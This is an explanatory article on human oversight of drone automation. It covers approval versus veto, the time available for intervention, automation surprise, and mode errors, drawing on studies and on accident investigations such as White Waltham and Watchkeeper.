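# Automation surprise and human authority in drone operation: approving, supervising and intervening

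## Drones, their operators and the terms for human authority

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. An operator on the ground controls it by radio, and a computer on the aircraft does some or nearly all of the flying. Many drones now take off, follow a route and land by themselves, and some also make choices, such as which object to track or which way to turn around a storm. The operator's control over what happens depends partly on authority. The aircraft may need permission before it acts, or it may be free to act until the operator orders it to stop. Control also depends on whether the operator understands what the aircraft is doing soon enough to use that authority. Sometimes the automation does something other than what the operator expects, which researchers call automation surprise.

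### From control sticks to typed commands

Even flying a small quadcopter by hand involves a computer. The aircraft steers by speeding up some of its four rotors and slowing down others many times a second. This is too fast for a person to do, so an onboard flight controller does it. The operator uses the sticks to set how far the aircraft tilts, climbs or turns. With satellite positioning switched on, the aircraft hovers in place when the operator lets go of the sticks.

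Small military drones could also follow a programmed route. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists the Wasp III, a hand-launched aircraft with a range of three miles and an endurance of 45 minutes, which an operator could fly manually or send along a route by satellite navigation. Pilots of the much larger Predator and Reaper sat at consoles with a stick and throttle, much as in a cockpit. The crew of a Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, uses a keyboard and mouse instead of a stick to enter waypoints, heights and speeds, and the aircraft's computer alone moves the control surfaces.

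A ground control station is the set of displays, controls and computers that a crew uses to command a drone. It may be a handheld controller with a screen or a cabin with separate seats for the pilot and the camera operator. Automation has not always reduced the number of people needed. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) noted in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, a survey of 53 works for the Canadian military, that most unmanned vehicles still needed several people each.

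The data link carries commands from the station to the aircraft and sends back video, position, speed and fault reports. Direct radio needs a mostly clear line of sight. Beyond the horizon, the signal goes by satellite, which can add a delay of a second or more. Because of this delay, a separate crew near the runway traditionally launched and landed the Predator and Reaper. The U.S. Air Force conceded in its plan that no communication system can guarantee that a message will arrive, because equipment fails and adversaries jam signals.

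When a drone loses its connection to the ground, which is known as lost link, it follows instructions stored in it beforehand. A consumer quadcopter typically climbs to a preset height and flies back to its take-off point. A large aircraft may go to a chosen spot, circle there in case contact returns, and then head for a runway. These instructions become outdated if nobody updates them during the flight. For example, a return height that clears the trees at the launch site may not clear a mast two kilometres away. While the link is down, nobody on the ground can approve, stop or correct what the drone does, whatever authority they had before.

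### Where the loop came from

The "loop" in these terms was originally a control loop, an arrangement that compares the state somebody wants with the state the machine is in and uses the difference to drive a correction. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a series of reports for NASA, devoted a volume entitled "Man in the Loop" to systems in which a person is one of the components. In early aircraft the pilot was an indispensable one, since the machine was unstable without him. Engineers even gave him an equation. In a simple tracking task, the ratio of the pilot's control movement to the error he sees on the display is roughly

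Y(ω) = K · e^(−jωτ) · (jωT₁ + 1) / [(jωT₂ + 1)(jωT₃ + 1)]

where ω is the frequency at which the error varies, j is the imaginary unit, K is how strongly the pilot corrects, and τ is the reaction delay, usually 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. T₁ stands for anticipation, T₂ for smoothing and T₃ for the lag of the muscles. A pilot adjusts K, T₁ and T₂ to suit the machine without thinking about it, but not instantly. Smith put the adjustment at up to 15 to 30 seconds, long enough to be catastrophic in an emergency.

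Smith also wrote that a pilot commanding a system that mostly runs itself needs enough information to exercise judgement and the means to interrupt or change any automatic function. To take over a loop after interrupting it, the pilot must already have been actively monitoring it. The phrase has since been widely used without these demanding conditions.

The term "on the loop" came later. The 2009 Air Force plan gave "man on the loop" in brackets as another name for "supervisory control". When the service published a plan for small drones in 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Colonel Brandon Baker's view that people could not keep physically flying Predators and Reapers. He wanted one pilot "on the loop", in charge of a fleet that largely flew itself, with a human still deciding on airstrikes. Here the phrase described a way of working and a ratio of people to aircraft more than a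 legal power.

The three-way division now in common use came from the debate over autonomous weapons. LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop* traces it to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty, which sorted weapons by whether a human must start the action, may abort it, or plays no part. A recent opinion article in The Cipher Brief draws the lines in nearly the same places. The definitions carry over to anything a drone does:

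- Human-in-the-loop (approval): the system may not take a given action until a person authorises it.
- Human-on-the-loop (veto): the system acts unless a supervising person stops it.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts with no person able to authorise or stop the action.

Each definition applies to a single action, and a flight involves many. A drone searching a flooded valley for survivors, for example, might carry a life raft. It releases the raft only when the operator presses a button, so the drop is human-in-the-loop. When a storm cell appears ahead, the drone displays a new route and takes it after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels, so the detour is human-on-the-loop. The flight controller corrects for gusts many times a second, too fast for anyone to approve or veto the corrections. Calling this drone "a human-in-the-loop system" would therefore be accurate only for the raft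 drop.

Armed forces also mix these arrangements. In Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief, people validate the targets that an AI platform named Avengers identifies in video, while the Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming drones without human approval for each intercept.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The operator of the flood drone spends most of the flight in supervisory control, setting goals, monitoring and occasionally intervening instead of steering continuously. The operator plans the search, enters the plan, watches the result, and takes over or reprograms the drone when something goes wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the growing number of such jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

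Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave the field its best-known scale while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the condensed wording that later papers made standard, the levels run as follows:

1. The computer offers no help; the human does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
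4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6, so the raft and the detour are one level apart. The next section covers the experiments comparing those two levels. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards, a distinction that the three loop terms leave out. This matters because an operator who never learns that the drone has changed its route cannot change it back.

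According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the then common idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers. Much of the later criticism treats them as design guidance. At a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), one participant objected that a single sliding scale oversimplifies the differences between automated systems.

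Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already answered part of that objection in 2000 by splitting the line into four functions, each with its own degree of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. On the flood drone, software scans all the video (gathering), marks shapes that look like people (analysis) and proposes a drop point (deciding), but the drone releases the raft only if the operator approves (acting). The approval comes only at the last function, so an operator who sees only the marked frames will never be asked about a survivor the software missed.

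Researchers dispute how well such models predict what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by David Kaber, accept that schemes based on stages of human information processing may not describe operators in complex real systems, and that predictions and observations differ frustratingly often. The levels and functions are still useful for describing how tasks are divided between people and automation, but they are much weaker evidence of how well either will perform them.

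### Knowing what the aircraft is doing

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who later served as the Air Force's chief scientist, developed the usual account of what an operator must know. She defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. To avoid losing the drone, the flood operator must perceive that the battery reads 30 per cent, understand that the headwind home will use most of it, and project that one more search leg would leave too little charge to return.

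Distance makes approving, supervising and intervening harder. At the 2018 workshop, Endsley listed the reasons: remote crews have trouble working out where the aircraft is and which way it faces, and their cameras show a narrow, poor picture and often don't point in the direction of flight. She also presented Air Force data showing a drone mishap rate six times that of crewed aircraft, with human factors a significant source of the mishaps. The comparison covers different aircraft on different missions, so the ratio does not measure the effect of remoteness alone.

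She also warned that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. This loss of awareness and readiness is called the out-of-the-loop problem. It is easy to confuse with a human-out-of-the-loop system, but even an operator with full authority to approve every action can suffer badly from it.

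Automation surprise is what such an operator may experience next. Earl Wiener, who studied airline pilots in the first computerised cockpits in the 1980s, reported the questions that crews asked about their automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings made "automation surprises" the title of a 1997 handbook chapter. They used the term for a gap between what the crew believes the automation is set up to do and what it actually does, including cases in which it fails to do something the crew expected. The machine need not be broken. A quadcopter that loses its satellite signal may drop from holding its position to merely holding itself level, and an operator who lets go of the sticks, expecting a hover, then watches it drift off with the wind. The flight controller has behaved as its designers intended. (The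 Watchkeeper crashes, two sections on, turn on hidden changes of this kind.)

### The "Humanwashing" objection

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" has become a way of making AI systems sound safe, much as greenwashing makes polluting products sound environmentally friendly. They say the phrase conflates two meanings of "loop". A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information, usually without expecting you to act, whereas in a control loop your output feeds back and changes what the machine does. Describing a person as "in the loop" therefore does not show whether they can affect the machine or only receive information about it.

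There is evidence that human involvement does not reliably help. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. Adding the human lowered performance when the AI alone was better than the human alone. This is a demanding benchmark, because a team can do worse than its better member and still do better than the person working unaided. The studies were also not about drones, and average accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. Someone who on rare occasions vetoes a disastrous action may be worth having even if their involvement leads to many small errors.

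Drones are also a partial exception to the argument. Wilson and colleagues accept that remotely supervised robots contain a real loop, with sensor data flowing one way and instructions the other. They criticize decision systems that lack the return path. The engineering phrase "human in the loop" accurately describes an operator flying a quadcopter. It is doubtful when the operator has a few seconds to approve a choice that software has made from video, with no other view of the scene.

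The objection is right about information and power, but "in the loop" and "on the loop" do indicate what the system does when the person does nothing. Everything else has to be written down separately for each function: which decision the person makes, what they can see when they make it, how long they have, and what happens if they don't respond. For the flood drone, the answers might look like this.

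| Decision | What the operator sees | Time available | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the raft | Live video, drop point, wind | Until the drone must leave for lack of battery | The raft stays on board |
| Detour around the storm | Old and new routes, weather, battery on arrival | 20 seconds | The drone takes the new route |
| Correct for a gust | The aircraft's attitude, after the event | None | The correction happens anyway |
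| Return after lost link | Last known position and the stored plan | None until contact returns | The drone follows the stored plan |

The time column can overstate how long an operator has to think. If a countdown shows 20 seconds and the operator spends 12 of them on another display, at most 8 remain for the decision. Over a satellite link, the operator must also send the cancel command early enough for it to arrive in time. The relevant measure is the intervention window, the time between the first available sign of a wrong action and the last moment when someone can still prevent it.

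An operator's silence is the hardest case to handle correctly. An operator who does not cancel the detour may have judged it safe, may be looking elsewhere, or may have sent a cancellation that never arrived, and the drone receives no signal in any of these cases. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by making the drone confirm that the link works before it starts the countdown, but that check cannot show whether the operator was watching.

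## Approval, veto and the time an operator has to act

An operator can have full authority to stop a drone and still be too late. The operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and enter a command. The command must then reach the aircraft and take effect. To prevent a wrong action, all of this has to fit inside the intervention window:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(command) + t(link) + t(response) ≤ W

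where W is the length of the window and each t is the time that one step takes. Under a veto, an operator who overruns W lets a wrong action go ahead. Under approval, an operator who takes too long over a good proposal loses the chance to carry it out.

### Where the seconds go

The pilot in Smith's equation reacts in a fraction of a second, but he is already looking at what matters, and supervisors often are not. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on strike missions, in two half-hour sessions. The researchers measured how long each operator took to correct a drone that was doing something useless or harmful, such as circling a target without orders or sitting in a danger zone. For 63 per cent of that time in the calmer session, and 72 per cent in the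 busier one, the operator had not realised that the drone needed attention. For only 5 and 11 per cent, the drone was waiting for the operator to finish with another drone. The operator spent the rest planning and entering commands for the drone in trouble.

The figure for lost awareness depends partly on the method, because the researchers assigned to that category any delay that didn't fit the other two. They also assumed that operators were always attending to the drone selected on the screen. Still, slow handling by operators and long queues together explain well under half of the lost time.

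Looking in the right place doesn't guarantee noticing either. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written at the U.S. Air Force's staff college, describes a simulator study of airline cockpits. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the evidence of an error missed it, because the page was a clutter of similar-looking numbers. (Why people monitor reliable automation so poorly is the subject of a later section.)

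Understanding and deciding are harder to time separately, and extra information can lengthen both. In one version of Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the display predicted periods of overload and suggested how to relieve them. Operators using it performed worst when plans changed often. The researchers think the forecast tempted them to rearrange all four drones' schedules when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. Only three people used that version, so the explanation is tentative.

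The same simulation also had a rule that made late decisions less useful. An operator could ask headquarters to postpone a target's deadline, and the chance of getting permission was

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had about an 86 per cent chance of success, and one made a minute ahead about 12 per cent. The designers chose this formula, so it measures nothing about real headquarters. But late decisions in flight have a similar problem, since a drone that is low on battery has fewer places to land with every minute.

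Entering the command may take one button press or a search through several menus. Radio link delays also shorten the time available to act, because the operator sees the first sign late and the command then takes time to reach the aircraft. An operator who wants confirmation that the command worked must also wait for the aircraft's reply.

Finally, the aircraft needs time to respond. A quadcopter can stop and hover almost where it is, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving and needs room to turn. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, a 2024 simulator experiment by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, participants complained that the aircraft did not start its turns immediately when ordered. Its flight dynamics made that impossible, but the display drew the new course as a straight line, which gave a false idea of how quickly the order would take effect.

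In an invented example, the flood drone from the previous section will detour around a storm after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels, but the new route crosses a power line. The operator needs 8 seconds to look back at the display, 4 to see the problem, 2 to decide and 2 to press the button, and the link takes 1 second to carry the command. That makes 17 seconds, with 3 to spare. If a radio call from a rescue boat delays the operator by 5 seconds, the cancellation arrives 2 seconds after the drone has begun its turn. Cancelling is no longer enough, and the operator has to order the drone back and wait for it to return.

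A countdown based on the average response time is too short. If operators take 17 seconds on average but vary by several seconds from one occasion to the next, many will miss a 20-second deadline. Designers need to know how long slow responses take as well as the average.

### When "abort" is the only command

Olson points out that the pilot of a modern airliner may be unable to intervene by taking the controls. A pilot landing in very poor visibility cannot fly the approach by hand with the required accuracy, and can correct a problem only by giving the automation another instruction. Many drone operators, such as the crew of a Global Hawk with its keyboard and mouse, are in that position throughout the flight. They can intervene only with a short list of orders, such as hold, return, land, abort or terminate the flight.

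An operator can use a single abort command before understanding the fault, which removes much of the time for understanding and deciding from the total response time. But the automation still has to fly the aborted landing, which needs power, fuel and a clear path. The command also works only if the software accepts it in its current mode, which is one reason the Watchkeeper crashes in the next section matter.

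Airline crews have died because they could not work out the right instruction to give. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot adjusted the tail to climb while the pilots, who had noticed that something was wrong, pushed to descend. Olson writes that they did not work out why the aircraft was resisting their inputs or that they needed to disconnect the autopilot, and the autopilot's design at that time did not let them overpower it with the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

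### Eleven seconds at White Waltham

A drone accident in England shows how a crew can lose time at the command stage. On 2 April 2024, a team at White Waltham Airfield in Berkshire was testing new software that let a drone track and follow things by camera in its automatic mode. The drone was a Malloy Aeronautics T005, a four-rotor aircraft weighing up to 4.5 kilograms. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) based its report on the aircraft's logs and the team's accounts.

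| Time after the fault appeared | The drone | The crew and the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The throttle surges as the pilot selects automatic mode. The drone pitches up and rolls left. | The crew can see an unexpected climb and turn. |
| Between 0 and 10 seconds | It keeps flying away to the left. | The pilot shouts "kill, kill, kill" and tries to terminate the flight from his main controller. Nothing happens, so he changes to his backup controller. |
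| About 10 seconds | The termination system activates. | The backup controller's command has worked. |
| About 11 seconds | The drone hits a parked aircraft. | The team believes that termination has failed. |

The drone damaged two empty parked aircraft and came to rest about 230 metres from its launch point. If it covered that whole distance after the surge, each second of delay let it travel roughly another 20 metres on average. The published timings omit the shout and the first failed command, so nobody can divide the ten seconds exactly between noticing, deciding and commanding.

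The crew had three ways to terminate the flight. The pilot could use his main controller or disconnect it so that the backup took over, and a colleague at a separate command unit could also send the order. In automatic mode, however, the software discarded termination commands from the main controller, so the pilot had to leave that mode first. No other drone the company produced worked this way, and the pilot did not know that this one did. He had about two hours of experience on this type, mostly in a simulator, and about five minutes of simulator training in terminating a flight.

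His colleague could have terminated the flight on hearing the shout and probably would have been faster. The AAIB thought the colleague was probably not primed to act, because the pre-flight briefing had not covered emergencies in enough detail. A backup person reduces the total time only if both people know when the backup should act.

There had been earlier chances to prevent the accident. Engineers had tested the software in a simulator that modelled a different drone, with less power for its weight and a slower throttle response, so the tests did not show how the T005 would behave. On the day of the flight, interference from extra processing hardware stopped the drone from receiving satellite positioning. The crew therefore could not set up a geofence, the software boundary that normally kept the drone inside the test area. The pilot at first meant to call off the flight, but changed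 his mind after learning that a more senior pilot had recently flown the same plan without a geofence, and because the crew could terminate the flight if anything went wrong. Without the automatic boundary, safety depended on a person acting quickly, and the quickest control didn't work in the mode under test.

The termination system passed the company's usual hangar check that day, but such a check proves only that a command works in the mode tested. Afterwards the company changed the software so that the main controller can terminate a flight in automatic mode. It also reduced the maximum bank angle in that mode from 60 to 30 degrees for early tests, and added the emergency procedures for each type to the preflight checklist.

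In *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13*, Dent reports a different view of what the pilot should have done. It comes from the advisory board of CHIRP, a British organisation that collects confidential safety reports, where Dent manages the drone programme. The board felt that the crew should have switched off automatic mode as soon as the drone turned unexpectedly. It admitted that nobody will ever know whether this would have solved the problem, but it would at least have made the main controller's termination command work. The board also suspected that the crew, having relied on termination to justify the flight, had prepared themselves to use it first whatever went wrong.

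"Switch it off again" is a sensible rule for saving time, but it can fail, as it did in an earlier accident. In June 2023 a larger Malloy drone, the T150, crossed its geofence while flying in a manual mode and changed to an automated one. The remote pilot promptly reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. According to the AAIB, he lost control because he made the change at a low throttle setting, and the drone hit the ground and was destroyed. Operators need to learn before the flight which commands are safe in each state of the aircraft, because they won't have time during it.

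Each added way to stop an aircraft can also stop it by accident. In March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca delivery drone shut down in flight while approaching a landing site next to a hospital in Coventry. The AAIB traced the accident to a software bug combined with the position of a safety pilot's controller. The controller was there to protect the flight, but it had been in the "disarm" position since before take-off.

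Waiting to stop a flight is sometimes better than stopping it as early as possible. In December 2025 an experimental fixed-wing drone over Salisbury Plain left its permitted area because of a navigation fault. The AAIB reports that the crew waited until they had confirmed the drone was over safe ground before terminating the flight. The operator has since changed the display to give the pilot a clear alert, which should help the pilot notice such a fault sooner.

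UK regulators have tried to make crews prepare for these choices. The Civil Aviation Authority's *AAIB investigation to Malloy Aeronautics T150* records a recommendation to the authority, the UK's aviation regulator, about flights that need its specific authorisation. Where an operator relies on a safety feature to reduce risk, its safety case should define that feature properly and include the procedures for using it. The recommendation would not have covered the flight at White Waltham, because the company flew it in the "open" category, which does not require such a safety case.

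### What happens when the operator says nothing

Operators will sometimes run out of time under any arrangement. If the system needs approval to act, it won't carry out good actions that a slow or distracted operator fails to approve in time. Wrong actions still get through when the operator approves them by habit, which is more tempting when nearly every proposal is right. If the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, good actions go ahead without delay, but so do wrong ones that the operator fails to catch.

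In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 choices, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are valid. With a veto, the operator catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. With approval, the operator accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones and misses the deadline on 10 per cent of the valid ones.

| Out of 1,000 choices | Veto | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions carried out | 20 (2%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Wrong actions stopped | 30 | 35 |
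| Valid actions carried out | 950 | 855 |
| Valid actions lost | 0 | 95 (9.5%) |

Approval prevents five more wrong actions than the veto and loses 95 valid ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Approval is the better choice when

p · (m − a) · C(wrong) > (1 − p) · d · C(lost)

where p is how often the system is wrong, m is the share of wrong actions that get past a veto, a is the share of wrong proposals that the operator approves, and d is the share of valid proposals that the operator misses. C(wrong) and C(lost) are the costs of a wrong action and a lost valid one. With the numbers above, a wrong action must cost more than 19 times as much as a lost valid one before approval pays. Dropping the only life raft in the wrong place might well meet that test. Taking an unnecessary detour probably wouldn't.

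The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. If it were wrong in only 1 per cent of cases and the operator behaved the same way, the ratio would rise from 19 to 99. Better automation therefore weakens the case for requiring approval, unless the rare mistakes are very harmful. If operators approve wrong proposals as often as they would have failed to veto them, a equals m, and approval prevents no more harm than a veto would while still losing valid actions.

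The example leaves out good actions that an operator cancels or rejects by mistake, and it treats a missed proposal as lost for good. Missing a proposal matters much less under approval if the drone can circle and repeat the proposal, and a wrong detour does less harm under a veto if it can be reversed. It makes sense to require approval for actions that nobody can undo and to use a veto for those that the operator has time to notice and can correct later. The same question arises with much more serious consequences in weapon strikes, which have their own section.

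### What experiments have found

Researchers usually call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control by asking 12 people to find targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for others, and nobody knew beforehand which kind they would get. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust also depended on the number of drones and the accuracy of the advice.

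This was a small experiment, and later results don't all agree with it. Durga (2011), in *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control*, a master's thesis from San José State University, had participants monitor one drone and then two under three management styles. They made more errors with two drones, but the styles did not differ significantly. That isn't proof that the styles are equally good, since an experiment can easily be too small to detect a difference. It does suggest that adding a second drone may matter more than changing who has to speak first. (How many drones one person can supervise comes up again in a later section.)

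Mitchell and colleagues included a form of veto in their four-drone experiment. In three of the four versions, a drone that reached its target circled until the operator armed and fired its weapon. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired automatically unless the operator stopped it during a 30-second warning. The researchers did not test a version in which the operator approved each action, because they considered it too similar to the others. The experiment therefore compares a veto with operators doing the work themselves, with varying amounts of help.

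Drones waited less time for attention under the veto than under the other three versions, although two of the three differences narrowly missed statistical significance. In the busy session, the veto group also scored higher than the group with workload forecasts, but not significantly higher than the other two groups.

The experiment offers only weak support for its summary's warning that operators with a veto mistakenly destroyed more friendly targets. Each group had only three people, and the differences between groups were not significant. Operators made eight such errors in all, seven of them in the busy session. The group with the most basic display, which had to order every shot itself, also appeared to make more of these errors than the two groups in the middle. In every case, headquarters had already taken the target off the list and announced the change with a red message and a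 sound. The evidence that busy operators miss such messages is stronger than the evidence that a veto makes them do so.

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, compared two intermediate levels of automation in a simulation where operators supervised several drones, with tasks including image analysis and weapon release authorisation. The level of automation affected how much operators relied on the computer but not how heavy they rated their workload, whereas more frequent events raised both workload and distress. Operators' reports that the job feels manageable are therefore a poor guide to how carefully they are checking.

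### Why consent breaks down

Approval is supposed to guarantee that a person has considered the action. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained goals that could not all be met, while in others the automated systems carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

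The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not reject or correct what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed these failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

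Olson's review of cockpit automation describes such an extra action. When a crew changes the landing runway in some flight computers, the computer also deletes the height restrictions entered for the descent, because they may no longer apply. Pilots often don't notice, since they check that the new runway is there and have no reason to look for deletions.

Suppose a drone operator approves a proposal to move the search to the next valley, and the software also resets the return height that somebody entered for the first valley. The operator considered the move carefully but never thought about the return height. More time would help only if the operator knew to look for the reset. A better proposal would list every change, including anything the software will delete.

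The study tested professional pilots in an airliner simulator, and drone operators may do better or worse. But drone software makes the same kind of proposal, and its operators often see less of the aircraft's surroundings than pilots do. The study gives good reason to doubt that pressing a button proves informed consent, particularly when the operator has to press it quickly.

### Removing the need to step in

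Another way to handle a short intervention window is to build an aircraft that needs the operator less often. Agbeyibor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this with 28 people who were not acting as pilots. Each sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and classified ships off a coast while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within weapons range. The simulated aircraft was crewed, so the participants had no radio delay.

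One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. The other avoided them by itself. It did this with a control barrier function, a mathematical rule for keeping a system inside a safe region. For each ship i, a quantity hᵢ is positive while the aircraft is out of range and zero at the edge. The computer then solves

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to dhᵢ/dt ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) for every ship i

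where û is the control input that the search plan calls for, u is the input that the aircraft actually uses, and αᵢ is a function that equals zero when hᵢ is zero. In other words, the aircraft stays as close as it can to its plan, but it must approach a danger zone more and more slowly and may not cross the edge.

With few ships, participants suffered almost no damage with either version. With many fast ships, they suffered more damage when they had to avoid the ships themselves, while automatic avoidance usually kept damage low. Scores also varied much less between participants with automatic avoidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.057 with it and 0.163 without it. Missions took longer with automatic avoidance because the aircraft flew around the ships. Not having to intervene clearly helped participants who were already busy.

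Automatic avoidance seemed to reduce participants' situation awareness. In the busy condition, 70.3 per cent answered a question about the scene correctly after flying with the simpler version, against 44.4 per cent after flying with automatic avoidance. Some of this gap may come from the questions, which differed between the two versions. One asked how many red targets had appeared, and the other asked which quarter of the search area had been emptiest. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with either version, so any loss of awareness wasn't caused by looking away.

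Automatic avoidance also sometimes failed. When several danger zones overlapped or closed in, no control input could satisfy the avoidance rule for every ship at once. The automated pilot then flew on towards the enemy ships without warning anyone, and participants who did not reroute it by hand took damage. Participants could detect the failure only by seeing on the map that the aircraft was heading for a zone it normally avoided.

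## How hidden modes surprise a crew: the Watchkeeper crashes

Many surprises in drone operation begin with a change that the display does not show, as when automatic avoidance failed silently in Agbeyibor and colleagues' experiment. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to an input or event. A mode error happens when an operator does what would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another. The pilot at White Waltham made this error when he tried to terminate the flight from his main controller while the aircraft was in automatic mode.

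He had selected that mode himself, but an aircraft can also change mode because a sensor fails, the battery falls below a limit or the next waypoint comes within range. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, described how such changes had spread through airliner cockpits, so pilots had to track changes they had not commanded. An operator may therefore be wrong about the current mode despite having known it a minute earlier and made no mistake since.

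### Comparing the machine with the operator's idea of it

Analysts can look for these traps before anyone flies. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) presents a method that uses two state machines, which are lists of states and the events that lead from one state to another. One machine describes what the automation does, and the other describes what an operator would expect it to do, given the display and the manual. The analyst starts both in matching states, feeds them every possible sequence of events, and looks for points where their states no longer match.

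Suppose the flood drone from the earlier sections has a "hold" command that makes it circle and a "resume" command that sends it back to its search. If the battery drops below the reserve while the drone is circling, the software changes what "resume" will do, but the display still shows HOLD.

| Actual state | Display | Effect of "resume" | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding, battery above reserve | HOLD | Continues the search | Continues the search |
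| Holding, battery below reserve | HOLD | Flies home | Continues the search |

The operator presses "resume" and watches the drone turn away from the valley. In symbols, the design has a trap of this kind if the drone can reach two states q₁ and q₂ such that

d(q₁) = d(q₂) but, for some event e, d(δ(q₁, e)) ≠ d(δ(q₂, e))

where d(q) is what the operator sees in state q, and δ(q, e) is the state that follows q after event e. The display is the same and the event is the same, but what follows is different. The analyst also has to decide which differences matter for the task, since nobody needs a separate label for every setting of the fuel pump.

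Two states that look alike can be safe if only the operator's own commands switch between them, because the operator can remember which one is active. In the example, the battery triggers the change, so the operator can't rely on memory. The designer can give the second state its own label, make "resume" do the same thing in both, or explain the difference in training. The comparison also reveals commands that the operator expects to work but the machine will ignore, as at White Waltham.

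The method has limits. The number of combinations grows quickly, so a computer usually has to search them. The result shows that a confusion is possible, but not how often it will happen. The method also relies on an assumption about what operators believe, and real operators may have been taught less than the manual contains, or something false.

### How a Watchkeeper lands

The British Army's Watchkeeper shows what such a trap can look like in a real aircraft. It is a surveillance drone supplied by Thales UK, with a wingspan of almost 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kilograms. A pilot, a payload operator and a captain send it commands from a container on the ground, while an onboard computer has full control of the engine and control surfaces. *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the Defence Safety Authority's inquiry into the loss of aircraft WK006, describes the automatic landing in detail.

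| Stage | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| Connect point, the last waypoint of the route | Lowers its flaps, slows from 65 to about 55 knots, switches on two laser altimeters and joins a 3-degree descent path |
| Final approach point, at least 1,200 metres from touchdown | Gives priority to holding the path, and aborts if it strays too far to the side, above or below |
| Underrun point, 500 to 2,000 metres from touchdown | Uses the laser altimeters to correct its satellite-based height |
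| 7 metres above the runway | Reduces the descent to 1.5 degrees and lines up with the runway |
| 1 metre above the runway | Opens a time window in which the software can register a landing |
| After registering a landing | Moves its tail surfaces to push the nose down, so that the nose wheel grips and can steer, and idles the engine |

A hook then catches a cable across the runway. Pushing the nose down is harmless when the wheels are on the ground, but a few metres up, it makes the aircraft dive.

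During the approach, the computer monitors the aircraft and abandons the landing if something goes out of limits. The aircraft then climbs away, the computer displays the reason, and the crew decide whether to try again. The Defence Safety Authority lists 21 causes of an abort, including the crew's own abort command. For 12 of them, the crew can select a specific override in advance so that the landing continues despite the fault. There are only 11 separate overrides because one covers two faults. If the crew could combine them freely, there would be 2,048 possible settings.

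Two of the override labels were swapped. The override called Altitude Deviation suppressed the abort for being too close to the ground, and the one called Ground Proximity suppressed the abort for leaving the descent path vertically. The inquiry calls this a known problem but doesn't list it among the causes of the WK006 crash, because the crew were following reference cards that showed which label to choose. A crew who relied on the labels alone would have removed the wrong protection.

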